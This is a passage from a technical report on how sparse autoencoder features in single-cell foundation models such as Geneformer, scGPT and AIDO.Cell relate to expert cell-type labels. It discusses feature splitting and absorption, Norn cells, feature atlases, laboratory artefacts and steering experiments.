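There is less evidence about how random seeds affect SAE features for cells. Schuster's bone marrow SAE had 5,318 working features, of which 908 were "local", meaning they were significantly more active in one cell type than in all the others. Other seeds gave similar numbers of working and local features. This is only weak evidence that different seeds find the same features, because two SAEs could each have about 900 local features and share few of them.

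Schuster also compared this SAE, which was trained on a network called multiDGD, with one trained on Geneformer's activations for the same cells. The two SAEs covered much the same biology but divided it up differently. Every biological process or function linked to a multiDGD feature was also linked to some Geneformer feature. But when Schuster paired individual features by the terms they shared, the average similarity was only 0.16. Local features made up 17% of the working features for multiDGD and 6% for Geneformer.

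Paulo and Belrose compared SAEs that decomposed the same activations of the same network, so the differences they found came entirely from the SAEs and don't imply that the networks themselves differ. Unstable features are therefore poor evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis, but they also make a single matching feature weaker evidence for it.

### Testing whether a division is real

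The first step is to check that several features share a label. Chanin and colleagues train a probe for a concept on the best single feature, then on the best two, and so on. They count a split whenever an extra feature raises the probe's F1 score by more than 0.03.

In the last section's invented table of twelve cells, a probe identifies CD8 T cells with an F1 of 0.67 using feature B alone and 0.92 using features A and B together. The increase shows that the probe needs both features, but not that either one marks a subtype of CD8 T cell. Feature A, for example, tracked the equipment for killing instead.

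To tell a real subtype from the product of an over-fine dictionary, a researcher can check whether the division recurs under several kinds of change. For example, training again with new seeds shows whether the division depends on the starting weights. Some agreement between runs is expected by chance. Two unrelated ways of dividing 100 cells into equal halves will agree on about 54 cells on average if the researcher labels the halves to maximise agreement. Agreement on 60 cells would therefore mean little, but agreement on 95 would be hard to explain by chance.

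Testing cells from other donors and laboratories then shows whether the division is specific to one dataset. A division is least likely to pass by accident when the test uses another kind of measurement, such as surface proteins or how the cells behave in a dish, because errors in RNA sequencing are unlikely to affect that measurement in the same way.

One of Schuster's B-cell features was strongest in a few naive B cells, which haven't yet met their target, and the genes linked to it suggested ageing. Ageing cells tend to pack more of their DNA into a closed form, and the cells where the feature was strongest had, on average, about a quarter less open DNA than those where it was weakest. This supports a real difference within the cell type, but the strong group had only 35 cells. multiDGD was also trained on measurements of open DNA as well as RNA, so the check wasn't independent of the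 network.

A division that does not recur in later runs may still be real. If an SAE has a 40% chance of finding a true subtype in any one run, four more runs would all miss it 13% of the time, and nine more would all miss it 1% of the time.

A division can also recur without separating real cell types. The T4 neurons of the fruit fly have four known subtypes, yet dividing them into five, six or seven groups was almost as repeatable as dividing them into four. A split along a continuous gradient can recur under every measurement, because the gradient is real and only the boundary is arbitrary. A researcher should therefore look for a gap by plotting the cells along the line joining the two groups. The plot should use the network's activations or the gene counts rather than SAE features, which switch on and off and can create a gap that isn't in the cells.

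### Norn cells

Sometimes the finer division is right and the experts' list is incomplete. In adults, the kidneys make most of the hormone erythropoietin (Epo), which increases the production of red blood cells when the body is short of oxygen. For decades, biologists couldn't establish which kidney cells made it. *Fount, fate, features, and function of renal erythropoietin-producing cells* (Dahl, Bapst and colleagues, 2022) describes several of the difficulties. The cells are rare and resemble the fibroblasts of ordinary connective tissue. The protein is usually undetectable in kidney tissue, and the cells make Epo RNA only in short bursts when oxygen is low, so a profile of one of these cells would often contain no trace of the gene that defines it.

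*Cellular microenvironment of erythropoietin‐producing cells in hypoxic and injured mouse kidneys* recounts how biologists solved the problem by breeding mice in which the cells that make Epo are permanently marked. They collected the marked cells, sequenced their RNA and measured which parts of their DNA were open. This led them to a new type, the Norn cell, which includes all the cells between the kidney's tubules that can make Epo, even though only a fraction do so at any time. According to the review *Fibroblasts*, Norn cells share many genes with fibroblasts and with pericytes, which wrap around small blood vessels, but still form a separate cluster. The evidence for this division included the cells' history of making Epo and the state of their DNA as well as their RNA.

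*Universal Cell Embeddings*, by Rosen, Roohani and colleagues, introduced a network that places cells from different species in a shared space. According to *Cross-Species Cell Embeddings*, a summary of their work, the network learned from 36.2 million cells of eight species, all but 2.3 million of them from humans and mice. It represents each gene by the protein the gene encodes, so it can handle genes from species that were not in its training data. During training it received a sample of 1,024 genes per cell, with a fifth of them hidden, and learned to predict which genes the cell was using.

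Rosen and colleagues embedded a set of mouse cells, clustered them and named the clusters by their marker genes. One cluster consisted of Norn cells. They then trained a simple classifier on these names and applied it to the network's training data. The classifier found candidate Norn cells in other species, and in organs where nobody had seen them.

The biologists who marked the mice discovered the Norn cell, and without their work the network's cluster would not have had that name. The network separated these cells from their close relatives without having been given cell-type names, and its results suggested where else to look for them. The candidates in other organs are still uncertain. Rosen and colleagues checked them by looking for genes typical of Norn cells, but that evidence comes from the same kind of data as the embedding, and a cell could express those genes without being able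 to make Epo. The marked mice would provide a better test, at least for the candidates in mouse organs.

If someone had scored the network against a list of cell types from a few years earlier, the Norn cluster would have looked like a needless division of the fibroblasts.

### Features with gaps

A general feature in an SAE can also fail to activate on some of the cases it should cover, which Chanin and colleagues call feature absorption. It happens when one concept implies a broader one, as "CD8 T cell" implies "T cell". The "CD8 T cell" feature then represents both concepts in CD8 T cells, and the "T cell" feature doesn't activate on them.

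Suppose the first number in an activation measures what all T cells have in common, and the second measures what is specific to CD8 T cells. The activations are (2, 0) for CD4 T cells, (2, 2) for CD8 T cells and (0, 0) for B cells. Both of these dictionaries rebuild every cell perfectly:

| | Without absorption | With absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of feature 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Direction of feature 2 | (0, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) |
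| Active in a CD4 T cell | Feature 1 | Feature 1 |
| Active in a CD8 T cell | Features 1 and 2 | Feature 2 only |
| Active in a B cell | Neither | Neither |

The second dictionary needs one fewer feature for each CD8 T cell, so training that rewards sparsity favours it. The encoder can keep feature 1 off in CD8 T cells by giving it the weights (1, −1), which produce a score of 2 for a CD4 T cell and 0 for a CD8 T cell.

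With absorption, feature 1 still has the direction for T cells in general, but it is active only in CD4 T cells. It would score perfectly on the one-to-one test for "CD4 T cell". A researcher would conclude that the network had a concept of CD4 T cells and no general concept of T cells, when in this example the reverse is true. One clue is that feature 1's encoder weights, (1, −1), differ from its direction, (1, 0). Chanin and colleagues suggest looking for such differences, although they can have other causes.

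Chanin and colleagues first produced absorption in a toy model with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one occurred only alongside another, the SAE's feature for the broader one stopped activating when both were present. They then studied how SAEs for Gemma 2 represent the first letter of a word. One feature seemed to mean "starts with S", with an F1 of 0.81, but it did not activate on the word "short". A feature for "short" activated instead. After they removed the "starts with S" direction from the "short" feature, switching that feature off no longer had much effect on the network's spelling, which shows that it had been carrying the information about the letter.

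They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released. It was more common in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active features. All of these tests concern spelling, so they don't show how common absorption is in single-cell networks. But in the toy model, a hierarchy and a preference for sparsity were enough to produce absorption, and the Cell Ontology's "is a" links describe such a hierarchy.

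Matryoshka SAEs are meant to fix this. Training requires the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activations by itself, as well as a larger part that includes the first, and so on up to the whole dictionary. A "T cell" feature in the first part can't leave out CD8 T cells, because that part has to reconstruct their activations without the narrower feature that would otherwise cover them. In a toy model, *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found absorption in a standard SAE but none in a Matryoshka SAE.

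*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that nested dictionaries also substantially reduced the splitting and merging of concepts in tests with Gemma 2. However, they take more compute to train and don't guarantee the same features from one run to the next. For cells, the nested parts might correspond to broad types, subtypes and finer groups, as in the large brain atlases, though someone would still have to choose the size of each part.

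### Other reasons a cell type has no feature

Rare cells contribute little to an SAE's training. Suppose 50 of the 592,317 cells in Tabula Sapiens Immune belong to a rare type, and a dedicated feature would reduce the error by one unit in each. Reducing every cell's error by about 0.00008 units would give the same total improvement, so the feature will often go to something more common. Paulo and Belrose found that the features that were active least often in one run tended to be missing from all the others.

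A dictionary may also be too small in general. Leask and colleagues showed this by adding features from a dictionary of 1,536 to one of 768 trained on the same layer of GPT-2. If a feature improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction, it carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. In the larger dictionary, 657 features (43%) had no close match in the smaller one, including a feature for the phrase "make sure", and adding such features usually improved reconstruction. So the smaller SAE had left some concepts out entirely and represented others more coarsely.

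In other cases, the information is present but no single feature holds it. In Schuster's larger simulation, individual SAE features almost perfectly matched the gene counts and the altered programs that directly determined them, but none represented the original core programs. Variables with only an indirect effect on the counts were generally harder to recover, and for known variables the SAEs did no better than simple methods such as principal component analysis. A cell type's effect on RNA is also indirect, because it works by changing which gene programs run. SAEs may therefore find features for the programs more easily than for the cell type itself.

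Finally, the RNA may not distinguish the type, in which case no SAE can find it. A probe that has access to all the network's activations helps to separate these explanations:

| Reason for the missing feature | Can the probe identify the type? | A further check |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption | Yes | See whether narrower features are active in the cells that the general feature misses |
| Dictionary too small | Yes | Train a larger dictionary |
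| Information spread over many features | Yes | See whether accuracy rises slowly as the probe uses more features |
| Too few cells of the type | Sometimes | Add more of these cells to the SAE's training data |
| Network failed to learn the type | No | Try a probe on the raw gene counts, which should succeed |
| RNA doesn't distinguish the type | No | Try the same probe on surface proteins or another measurement |

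### The return to neurons

If so much depends on the SAE, one solution is to do without it. Each layer of a network like Geneformer contains simple units called MLP neurons, which combine the incoming numbers and add their results to the activations. In 2023, researchers largely agreed that these neurons were too hard to interpret directly. Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron was not "a natural unit for human understanding", because many neurons respond to mixtures of unrelated things.

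In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this view was mostly mistaken. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activity separately, and estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B about 90% of these halves have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. Cammarata offers this as a working hypothesis and says that the percentages depend on what counts as one thing. Counts of cell types depend on the same kind of choice.

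Other results point the same way. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a language model's computations can be described as sparsely with neurons as with SAE features. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92% of neuron activations in another language model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic looked at what neurons add to the activations instead of what makes them active. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

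A model may use many neurons even when each one is readable. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 language models. Larger models needed more neurons, though these made up a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number needed for each word or part of a word rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. A cell type could likewise be spread over many neurons that each make sense alone. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, though better than keyword searches.

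These studies may not contradict the finding by Claye and colleagues that an immunologist could interpret SAE features more easily than single neurons. The "neurons" in that comparison were individual numbers in the cell embedding, not MLP neurons. Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that networks pack extra concepts into the activations that pass between layers, where space is limited, but not into the MLP neurons, where the interference would be too damaging. If that is right, both findings could hold for scGPT, because its embedding comes from the activations between layers.

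The evidence for readable MLP neurons comes from image and language models, so someone would need to repeat the work on Geneformer or scGPT. Neurons are fixed once the network is trained, so researchers would not have to choose a dictionary size or a second seed. But the neurons would not settle how finely to divide cells. Cammarata trained image networks across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that a small one might have a single neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for specific cars. Similarly, a larger Geneformer might divide T cells more finely than a smaller one, and researchers would still need other measurements to tell which divisions were real.

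## When features cut across cell types

The feature in the opening case cuts across CD4 and CD8 T cells, whereas a feature that divides CD8 T cells into subtypes stays within one of the experts' categories. Features for cell division, stress or immune activation would also cut across the experts' categories, since all of these occur in many types of cell.

### Why shared processes make efficient features

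Suppose a tissue contains ten cell types, and each cell is resting, dividing, stressed or activated. A dictionary with a feature for every combination of type and state would need 10 × 4 = 40 features. With one feature for each type and one for each state, it would need only 10 + 4 = 14. The difference grows if states can overlap. If three processes can each be on or off, there are eight possible conditions per type. The dictionary would then need 80 features to cover every combination, but only 13 if it had one for each type and each process.

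Shared features are also easier to learn. If the 40 combinations are equally common, each makes up 2.5% of the cells, while each state makes up 25%. A network therefore gets ten times as many examples of "dividing" as of "dividing T cell". It can also apply what it learns about division to a type that rarely divides in its training data.

An SAE with a large dictionary may still merge type and state into features such as "activated CD8 T cell". A network can reuse one representation of a process across cell types only to the extent that the process has much the same effect in each. If cell division switched on 100 genes in all cells and another 20 only in T cells, the network would need something extra to represent those 20.

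Biologists have looked for shared processes in gene activity without using neural networks. In *Identifying gene expression programs of cell-type identity and cellular activity*, Kotliar, Veres and colleagues (2019) distinguish identity programs, which belong to one cell type, from activity programs, which any cell may run while doing a particular thing. Their method describes each cell as a mixture of programs. They tested it on 15,000 simulated cells of 13 types, with one activity program running in some cells of four types. When 5% of the genes it selected were wrong, the method found 61% of the activity program's genes. Clustering found 56%, even when given the correct clusters, and it also wrongly assigned some activity genes to the cell types' identities.

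Kotliar and colleagues found 28 identity programs and only three activity programs in 52,600 cells from brain organoids (small, lab-grown pieces of brain-like tissue). So a few shared programs can be active across many cell types, and the number of features for types or processes is a poor measure of how much each one matters.

T cells have a larger share of such programs. *Reproducible single-cell annotation of programs underlying T cell subsets* found 46 programs that recur among 1.7 million T cells from 700 people, including programs for dividing and killing. The paper describes a continuum of T cell states without clearly distinct subsets. Walker (2025) argues that because functions such as killing recur across T cell subsets, common regulatory programs must drive them. This is likely but not certain, since two lineages could perform the same function through different regulators. Zhang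 and colleagues found that the same surface marker can indicate different programs depending on the cell's lineage and surroundings.

### Kendiukhov's atlas of Geneformer and scGPT

The largest survey of features in single-cell networks is Kendiukhov's atlas, published in March 2026. It covers every layer of Geneformer, with 82,525 working features, and scGPT, with 24,527. To find out what a feature represents, Kendiukhov took the 20 genes at which it was most active and checked whether they overlapped more than expected with gene sets in five databases of pathways, protein interactions and regulators. In total, 52.4% of Geneformer's features and 31.0% of scGPT's had such an overlap with at least one gene set.

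Kendiukhov then grouped features that tend to be active at the same genes in the same cells. The measure of this is pointwise mutual information:

PMI(i, j) = log₂ [ P(i, j) / ( P(i) P(j) ) ]

P(i) is the share of gene positions at which feature i is active, and P(i, j) is the share at which features i and j are both active. Two features that are each active at 1% of positions would coincide at 0.01% by chance. If they coincide at 0.08%, their PMI is log₂ 8, or 3. Kendiukhov linked pairs of features with high PMI and used the Leiden algorithm to group them into modules. There were 141 modules across Geneformer's 18 layers and 76 across scGPT's 12.

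The modules correspond to processes rather than cell types. Geneformer's earliest layer has six: cell division, immune signalling, metabolism, protein production, protein quality control, and the cell's internal skeleton and attachments. A later layer has eight, including stress response, cell movement and differentiation (a cell becoming more specialised).

But cell types do appear in the atlas. Kendiukhov ran 3,000 immune, kidney and lung cells of 56 types through scGPT and found that 2,028 of the 2,048 features (99.0%) at one layer were enriched in at least one type.

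The two findings are compatible because enrichment is a lenient test. Suppose a feature for immune activation is active in 30 of 100 killer T cells and in 290 of the other 2,900 cells. It is three times as common among killer T cells, a difference far too large to be chance, even after correcting for every pairing of a feature with a type. Yet 91% of the cells in which it is active belong to other types. BioScore would penalise such a feature as impure if someone matched it to killer T cells. The 99.0% figure means that nearly every feature is more common in some types than in others, as almost any biological process would be.

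### One cell line, one gene at a time

Two choices in the atlas made processes easier to find than cell types. First, Kendiukhov trained the main Geneformer SAEs on 2,000 cells of K562, a leukaemia cell line grown in laboratories for decades. These cells differ in whether they are dividing and how stressed they are, but all are one type. SAE training rewards features that account for differences between inputs, so training only on K562 does not reward a feature that distinguishes T cells from neurons.

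The cell line also shows that the features' names are imprecise. One feature is labeled "B cell activation", although K562 contains no B cells. A later paper on the same features lists one as "Herpes simplex infection". The names come from overlaps with gene sets in the databases, but an overlap doesn't establish that the named process is happening, because the same genes can take part in several processes.

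The scGPT dictionaries avoid this problem, since Kendiukhov trained them on cells from three kinds of tissue. However, both sets of SAEs describe a network's activations at one gene in one cell, not the cell as a whole. An invented example shows why that matters. In a cell with 2,000 genes, suppose a process feature has a strength of 5 at 20 genes, and a cell-type feature has a strength of 0.5 at all 2,000. Leaving out either one would add the same squared error over the whole cell:

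20 × 5² = 500 and 2,000 × 0.5² = 500

But the cell-type feature would need one of the 32 available places at every gene, while the process feature needs one at only 20 genes. A top-k SAE keeps only the highest-scoring features at each gene, so it would usually drop a feature with a strength of 0.5.

An SAE trained on whole-cell embeddings has the opposite bias. When the embedding is an average over all the genes, as in the original Geneformer, the process feature has a strength of only 0.05, compared with 0.5 for the cell type feature. So the same network could appear to represent cells by process or by cell type, depending on where a researcher attached the SAE.

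This can't be the whole explanation for cross-cutting features, because Claye and colleagues used whole-cell embeddings and still found features for processes and one for cytotoxic lymphocytes in general.

A feature in the atlas may also represent a gene more than a process. The share of Geneformer features linked to known biology is highest in the first two layers, before the network has combined much information from different genes. A "cell division" feature there might be active whenever the network processes a gene involved in division, whether or not the cell is dividing. A simple check would be to compare the feature's strength at the same gene in dividing and resting cells.

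### Do similar module counts reflect biology?

Geneformer has 6 to 12 modules per layer and scGPT has 5 to 7. These ranges overlap even though Geneformer's dictionaries are more than twice as large. Kendiukhov infers that the number of programs depends more on biology than on the network.

The clustering method offers another explanation, because Kendiukhov ran Leiden at a fixed resolution of 1. If q modules each have an equal share of the links, the modularity formula from earlier in the report reduces to:

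H = (share of links inside modules) − γ/q

At a resolution γ of 1, going from 6 modules to 12 improves the last term by 1/6 − 1/12, or about 0.083, so the finer division scores better only if the additional links it cuts make up less than 8.3% of all links. At a resolution of 3, the limit is 25%. The number of features doesn't appear in the formula, so two dictionaries of very different sizes will give the same number of modules if their links have a similar pattern. Kendiukhov used the same k and built the links the same way in both dictionaries.

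The networks are also more alike than they appear in the atlas. Kendiukhov says Geneformer was trained to predict the next gene in a list, but Kedzierska and colleagues say it was trained to recover hidden genes, essentially as scGPT was.

Comparing the contents of the modules at a range of resolutions would be more informative than comparing how many there are. Kendiukhov has done something closer to this by switching features off and recording which later features change. According to a blog post about the work, *sparse autoencoders for single cell models*, 1,142 pairs of biological topics are connected in both networks, more than ten times as many as expected by chance. This is better evidence that the networks learned similar things, though they learned from similar data.

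### What happens when a feature is switched off

A feature that follows a process might have no effect on the network's predictions. To test this, Kendiukhov set each of 50 well-annotated features from one layer of Geneformer to zero and ran the remaining layers. Kendiukhov then compared how much the predictions changed at genes in the feature's named process with how much they changed at all other genes. The median ratio of the first change to the second was 2.36. The ratio was above 2 for 30 of the features and above 10 for six.

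This result is weaker than it looks because Kendiukhov named each feature after the genes at which it was most active, and switching a feature off directly changes the activations only at the genes where it was active. A feature that represented only a list of cell-division genes would therefore also get a high ratio. The highest ratio, 114.5, is so large in large part because its denominator, the average change at other genes, was only 0.002.

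In scGPT the median ratio was 0.98, and none of the 50 features tested reached 2. But Kendiukhov had not saved the cells' real expression values and gave every gene a value of 1 instead, so the test provides little evidence about how scGPT behaves on real cells.

Kendiukhov also tested whether the features reflect which genes control which, using data from an experiment that turned down one gene at a time in K562 cells. The test covered 100 of these genes, 48 of which code for transcription factors, proteins that switch other genes on or off. At least one feature changed in 92 of the 100 cases, so turning down a gene usually affected Geneformer's activations. But the features that changed involved the factor's known targets for only 3 of the 48 transcription factors.

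Kendiukhov concludes that Geneformer has learned which genes are active together but very little about which ones regulate which. To check whether this result was specific to K562, Kendiukhov trained new SAEs on a mixture of K562 and other tissues. The number of successes rose from three to 5 of 48, but none of the original three was among them. With the usual 5% threshold, 48 tests would produce two or three successes by chance, so neither result is clear evidence that Geneformer has learned anything about regulation.

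The conclusion is plausible, but the test may have been too weak to detect such knowledge. It used 20 cells for each gene, an average of only 2.5 features responded, and the database of known targets is incomplete. Knowing how often the targets' raw RNA counts changed in the same cells would help, because if they rarely changed, the features had little to respond to.

Testing features one at a time can also understate their importance. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, switched off groups of three related features and found that the combined effect was only about 59% of the sum of the separate effects. Several features carry much of the same information, so a network could rely heavily on a process and still change little when one feature representing that process is switched off.

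The same paper traced the effects of all 4,065 regularly active features in one Geneformer layer. Of the 20 that influenced the most later features, eight had no label linking them to known biology. About nine would be expected by chance, since 46% of all the features traced had no label. The result therefore doesn't support the claim in Kendiukhov's blog post that the most important features disproportionately lack biological labels. It does support the paper's more modest point that researchers who study only labelled features will miss many influential ones.

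Another experiment in the paper shows that a feature's correlations can be a misleading guide to its effect. Kendiukhov amplified 14 features that are more active in mature immune cells than in immature ones. Nine of them pushed the network's predictions for immature cells away from maturity on average. The three in the last layer pushed the predictions for every cell towards maturity. All the shifts were tiny, at most about 0.003 on a similarity scale that runs to 1.

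### Features that track the laboratory

Some cross-cutting features reflect how a laboratory handled the cells. Cells that a laboratory processes together form a batch, and batches can differ in sequencing technology, chemicals or timing. These differences affect many genes in many cell types, so information about the batch helps a network predict hidden genes. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Features in Single-Cell Foundation Models* examined scGPT, scFoundation and Geneformer and found features for both technical and biological signals in all three. The networks encoded this information differently, depending on their design and training. Changing certain features reduced the technical effects in a network's output while preserving the main biological signal.

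An earlier version of the study, on scGPT and scFoundation alone, reported that many features captured information about cell types across several studies but often did not combine it into one general representation. This is a partial exception to the argument from efficiency. Fourteen features could describe ten cell types from four laboratories, with one for each cell type and one for each laboratory, but a network or its SAE may instead have separate features for "T cell in this study" and "T cell in that one". Training evidently doesn't always separate a cell's type from the study it was measured in. *Evaluating the Utilities of Foundation Models in Single‐Cell Data Analysis* likewise found that programs designed to remove batch effects did so better than foundation models that had no further training.

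Technical effects are hardest to recognise when they act through the cells' own biology. For example, laboratories break up tissue with enzymes, often at body temperature, and this stresses the cells. *Systematic assessment of tissue dissociation and storage biases* compared mouse kidneys broken up at warm and cold temperatures. In the warm samples, 64 genes were more active in at least one of 15 cell types. Junb and Jund, two genes that respond quickly to stress, were more active in seven types, and the related genes Jun and Fos in five. A feature for these genes would cut across cell types and look like a stress response, which in a sense it would be, although the laboratory procedure caused the stress.

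The same genes also respond to events in the living animal. Neurons switch on Fos when they are strongly active, so neuroscientists use it to find the cells that respond to an experience. But *Nuclear RNA-seq of single neurons reveals molecular signatures of activation* found that breaking up brain tissue with an enzyme switched on such genes whatever the animal had been doing. A feature for "recently active neuron" could therefore track the animal's experience or how its brain tissue was prepared.

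Biologists have several ways to separate a cell's response to dissociation from its earlier state in the tissue. *A two-pronged strategy eliminates dissociation artifacts for high-fidelity neuroimmune single-cell transcriptomics* added drugs that stop cells from making new RNA and protein while the tissue is broken up. Biologists can also sequence nuclei from frozen tissue, which can't respond to the procedure, although the review *Single-cell Transcriptomics in Autoimmune Diseases* notes that this loses RNA from outside the nucleus and makes immune receptors harder to detect. *A single‐cell RNA labeling strategy for measuring stress response upon tissue dissociation* chemically marked the RNA that zebrafish cells made during the procedure to distinguish it from the RNA they already had. It found a core response common to many cell types and further responses specific to particular types,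 so one shared "stress" feature would capture only the common part.

### Steering CD4 T cells towards CD8

If a feature represents a process that the network uses, changing the feature should change the network's output in a predictable way. *Dissecting and Steering Cell Identity in a Single-Cell Foundation Model* tested this in AIDO.Cell, using an SAE trained on a small public set of blood cells. About 64% of the SAE's features had a significant link to known biology, compared with 34% of the network's raw activations. According to a log of the project, *SAEs on AIDO.Cell* (2026), an older linear method produced equally specific features. Some of the SAE's features represent processes common to many cells, such as cell division and oxygen use, while others are specific to B cells.

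*Steering single features* (2026) describes the simplest experiment, which multiplies one feature by a chosen factor. Amplifying a B-cell feature raised the predicted activity of B-cell genes, and reversing it lowered them. But amplifying a feature for defence against viruses suppressed the antiviral genes. A feature's name, which comes from the genes that activate it, may therefore not show the direction of its effect.

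Moving a CD4 T cell's embedding toward those of CD8 T cells takes more than one feature. In *Steering cell identity* (2026), an algorithm searched for factors by which to multiply each feature so that CD4 cells' embeddings would move closer to the average CD8 embedding, with a penalty to keep most features unchanged. It altered 51 features noticeably, and 931 of 1,144 CD4 cells (81%) moved closer, though usually not by much. The altered features involved killing, CD8 T cell activation, the display of class I molecules and some general housekeeping.

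But the predicted activity of CD8A and CD8B, the genes that encode the CD8 protein, hardly changed. The method had made the cells more like typical CD8 cells without giving them the marker immunologists use to define the type.

One likely reason is that the average CD8 embedding reflects both lineage and the ability to kill. Suppose 60% of the CD8 cells in a blood sample are equipped to kill, compared with 10% of the CD4 cells. The difference between the two averages then includes half of the killing program, so an algorithm can move a CD4 cell closer to the CD8 average by adding killing without changing lineage. A fairer test would steer CD4 killer cells towards CD8 killer cells, so that only lineage differed. Without that test, the experiment is weak evidence that AIDO.Cell has a direction for CD8 lineage and somewhat better evidence that it has reusable programs that are common in CD8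 cells.

The result also depended on the target. *Latent vs. expression objective* (2026) repeated the search but targeted the gene activity of CD8 cells in the network's output instead of their embedding. The predicted activity of the main CD8-related genes moved much closer to the target, but 83% of the cells moved further from the average CD8 embedding. Two cells with similar embeddings in this network may therefore differ in predicted gene activity.

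*Probing regulatory logic* (2026) tested whether one AIDO.Cell feature captures cause and effect between genes. The feature's genes include TBX21, a regulator best known for controlling a class of CD4 helper cells, but the test used the feature in CD8 cells, so it is a good example of a program shared between the lineages. If AIDO.Cell had learned that TBX21 controls the other genes, changing the feature at TBX21 should have affected those genes more than changing it at those genes affected TBX21. The effects were about equal in both directions. This agrees with Kendiukhov's result for Geneformer, though the test covered only one regulator and three of its targets.

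### Processes, artefacts and coincidences

A feature that cuts across cell types could represent a real process, an artefact of the laboratory, or a set of genes that happen to vary together in the training data without a common cause. For example, if most of the activated T cells in a dataset came from older donors, one feature might combine activation with ageing. Experiments on cells can help to separate these possibilities:

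| Test | Real shared process | Laboratory artefact | Coincidental correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split one sample and process the halves differently | The feature changes little | The feature follows the procedure | The feature changes little |
| Measure new donors and tissues with one procedure | Its genes still vary together | It appears wherever the procedure does | Its genes may vary separately |
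| Trigger the supposed process in living cells | Its genes respond together | It responds little beyond the effect of handling | Only some of its genes respond |

A study's design limits what anyone can learn from its data. If one laboratory supplied all the activated cells and another supplied all the resting ones, no analysis of those cells could separate the effects of activation from differences between the laboratories.

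Whether the network uses the feature is a separate question. A network can rely on an artefact to make its predictions, and it can contain information about a real process without using it for a given prediction. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues point out that finding biological information in a network doesn't establish how it is used in later predictions. Switching features off, preferably in groups because of the redundancy, tests their role in the network, but only experiments on cells can test their role in biology.

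To test the feature in the opening case, a researcher could activate CD4 and CD8 T cells in a dish and see whether the feature's genes respond together in both. The researcher could then check whether the cells with the strongest response kill more target cells. If both are true, the feature represents a real process, even though no expert label covers exactly the same cells.

Several theories of natural kinds would lead us to expect features that cut across cell types. On Slater's account, a gene program is a stable cluster if its genes reliably occur together, whichever cell types it appears in. Khalidi's account also requires the program to cause further traits. A killing program would meet this requirement if triggering it made both CD4 and CD8 cells able to kill. Pluralists accept that kinds can overlap. A conventionalist would expect a model to learn shared programs whenever its training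 task rewards them, as filling in hidden genes does.

Essentialists can accept that the process is real without counting it as a kind, just as gold and copper both conduct electricity but are different elements. But they can't easily explain why a network would learn the shared processes well and the supposed types badly if the training data were good enough to reveal both.

Slater and Khalidi could also disagree about how many kinds a shared feature represents. If different regulators control killing in CD4 and CD8 cells, Slater could still recognise one kind, because the same traits hold together in both. Khalidi might recognise two, because the causes differ. Training a network only to predict which genes occur together would do little to make it distinguish the two.

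## What to do when features and categories disagree

A researcher who finds a feature that matches no expert category can trust the experts, trust the feature, or treat both as possibly wrong and look for more evidence. Each policy suits some cases, but only further evidence can show whether the category or the feature is wrong.

### Three policies

The simplest policy is to treat the expert labels as the truth and count every mismatch as the network's error. Most benchmarks work this way because it gives each network a score that other laboratories can reproduce. The policy is also often right, since immunologists base their labels partly on experiments with living cells, which a network trained on RNA counts doesn't receive, and a network that confuses neurons with muscle cells has almost certainly failed. But people who follow this policy can't learn that a label is wrong. For example,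 the cluster of Norn cells would have counted as an error until biologists updated their lists and as a success afterward, although the network hadn't changed.

The opposite policy treats features as discoveries and labels as outdated. One argument for it is that a network trains on more cells than any biologist could examine, and without the traditional names. But a network doesn't come with one definite set of features. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an SAE's features as a useful way to break down a network's activity rather than a complete list of what the network uses. An SAE trained with another seed may find different features, so a list of new cell types from a single SAE would be premature.

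Treating labels and features as two fallible summaries of the same cells avoids both problems, but it is slow because a dictionary has thousands of features and one test is rarely enough. Suppose one in twenty mismatched features marks a real group that the experts missed, and that 90% of those features and 10% of the others pass any given test. A feature that passes one test has a 32% chance of marking a real group. Passing a second test raises the chance to 81%, and passing a third raises it to 97%.

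These figures assume that the tests go wrong for different reasons. The effects of laboratory stress could look like real biology in three analyses of the same RNA counts, and the three would then provide little more evidence than one. It therefore makes sense to run the cheap computational tests first and save laboratory work for the few features that pass. When several independent kinds of evidence already support a label, as they do for neurons, it is still reasonable to trust the label by default.

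### Testing the T-cell feature

Suppose the main genes of the feature in the opening case include GZMB, which makes "equipped to kill" the obvious guess for what the feature represents. The results below are all hypothetical.

The researcher should check the SAE first, because it can split or absorb a concept that the network represents cleanly. This means retraining it with new seeds, with a smaller and a larger dictionary, and with a different method, such as a Matryoshka SAE. If the feature appears in nine runs out of ten, it is unlikely to be a product of the SAE's starting weights. If it appears only once, the researcher should stop treating it as a category, though it may still reflect something real. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that features which recur across seeds carry most of the information a language model needs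 for its predictions. The unstable features mattered little individually, but they often reflected a small subspace that did recur and that each SAE divided differently. For example, one run might produce separate features for killing and activation, while another produces two blends of them. The researcher should therefore compare the planes that these pairs span as well as the individual directions.

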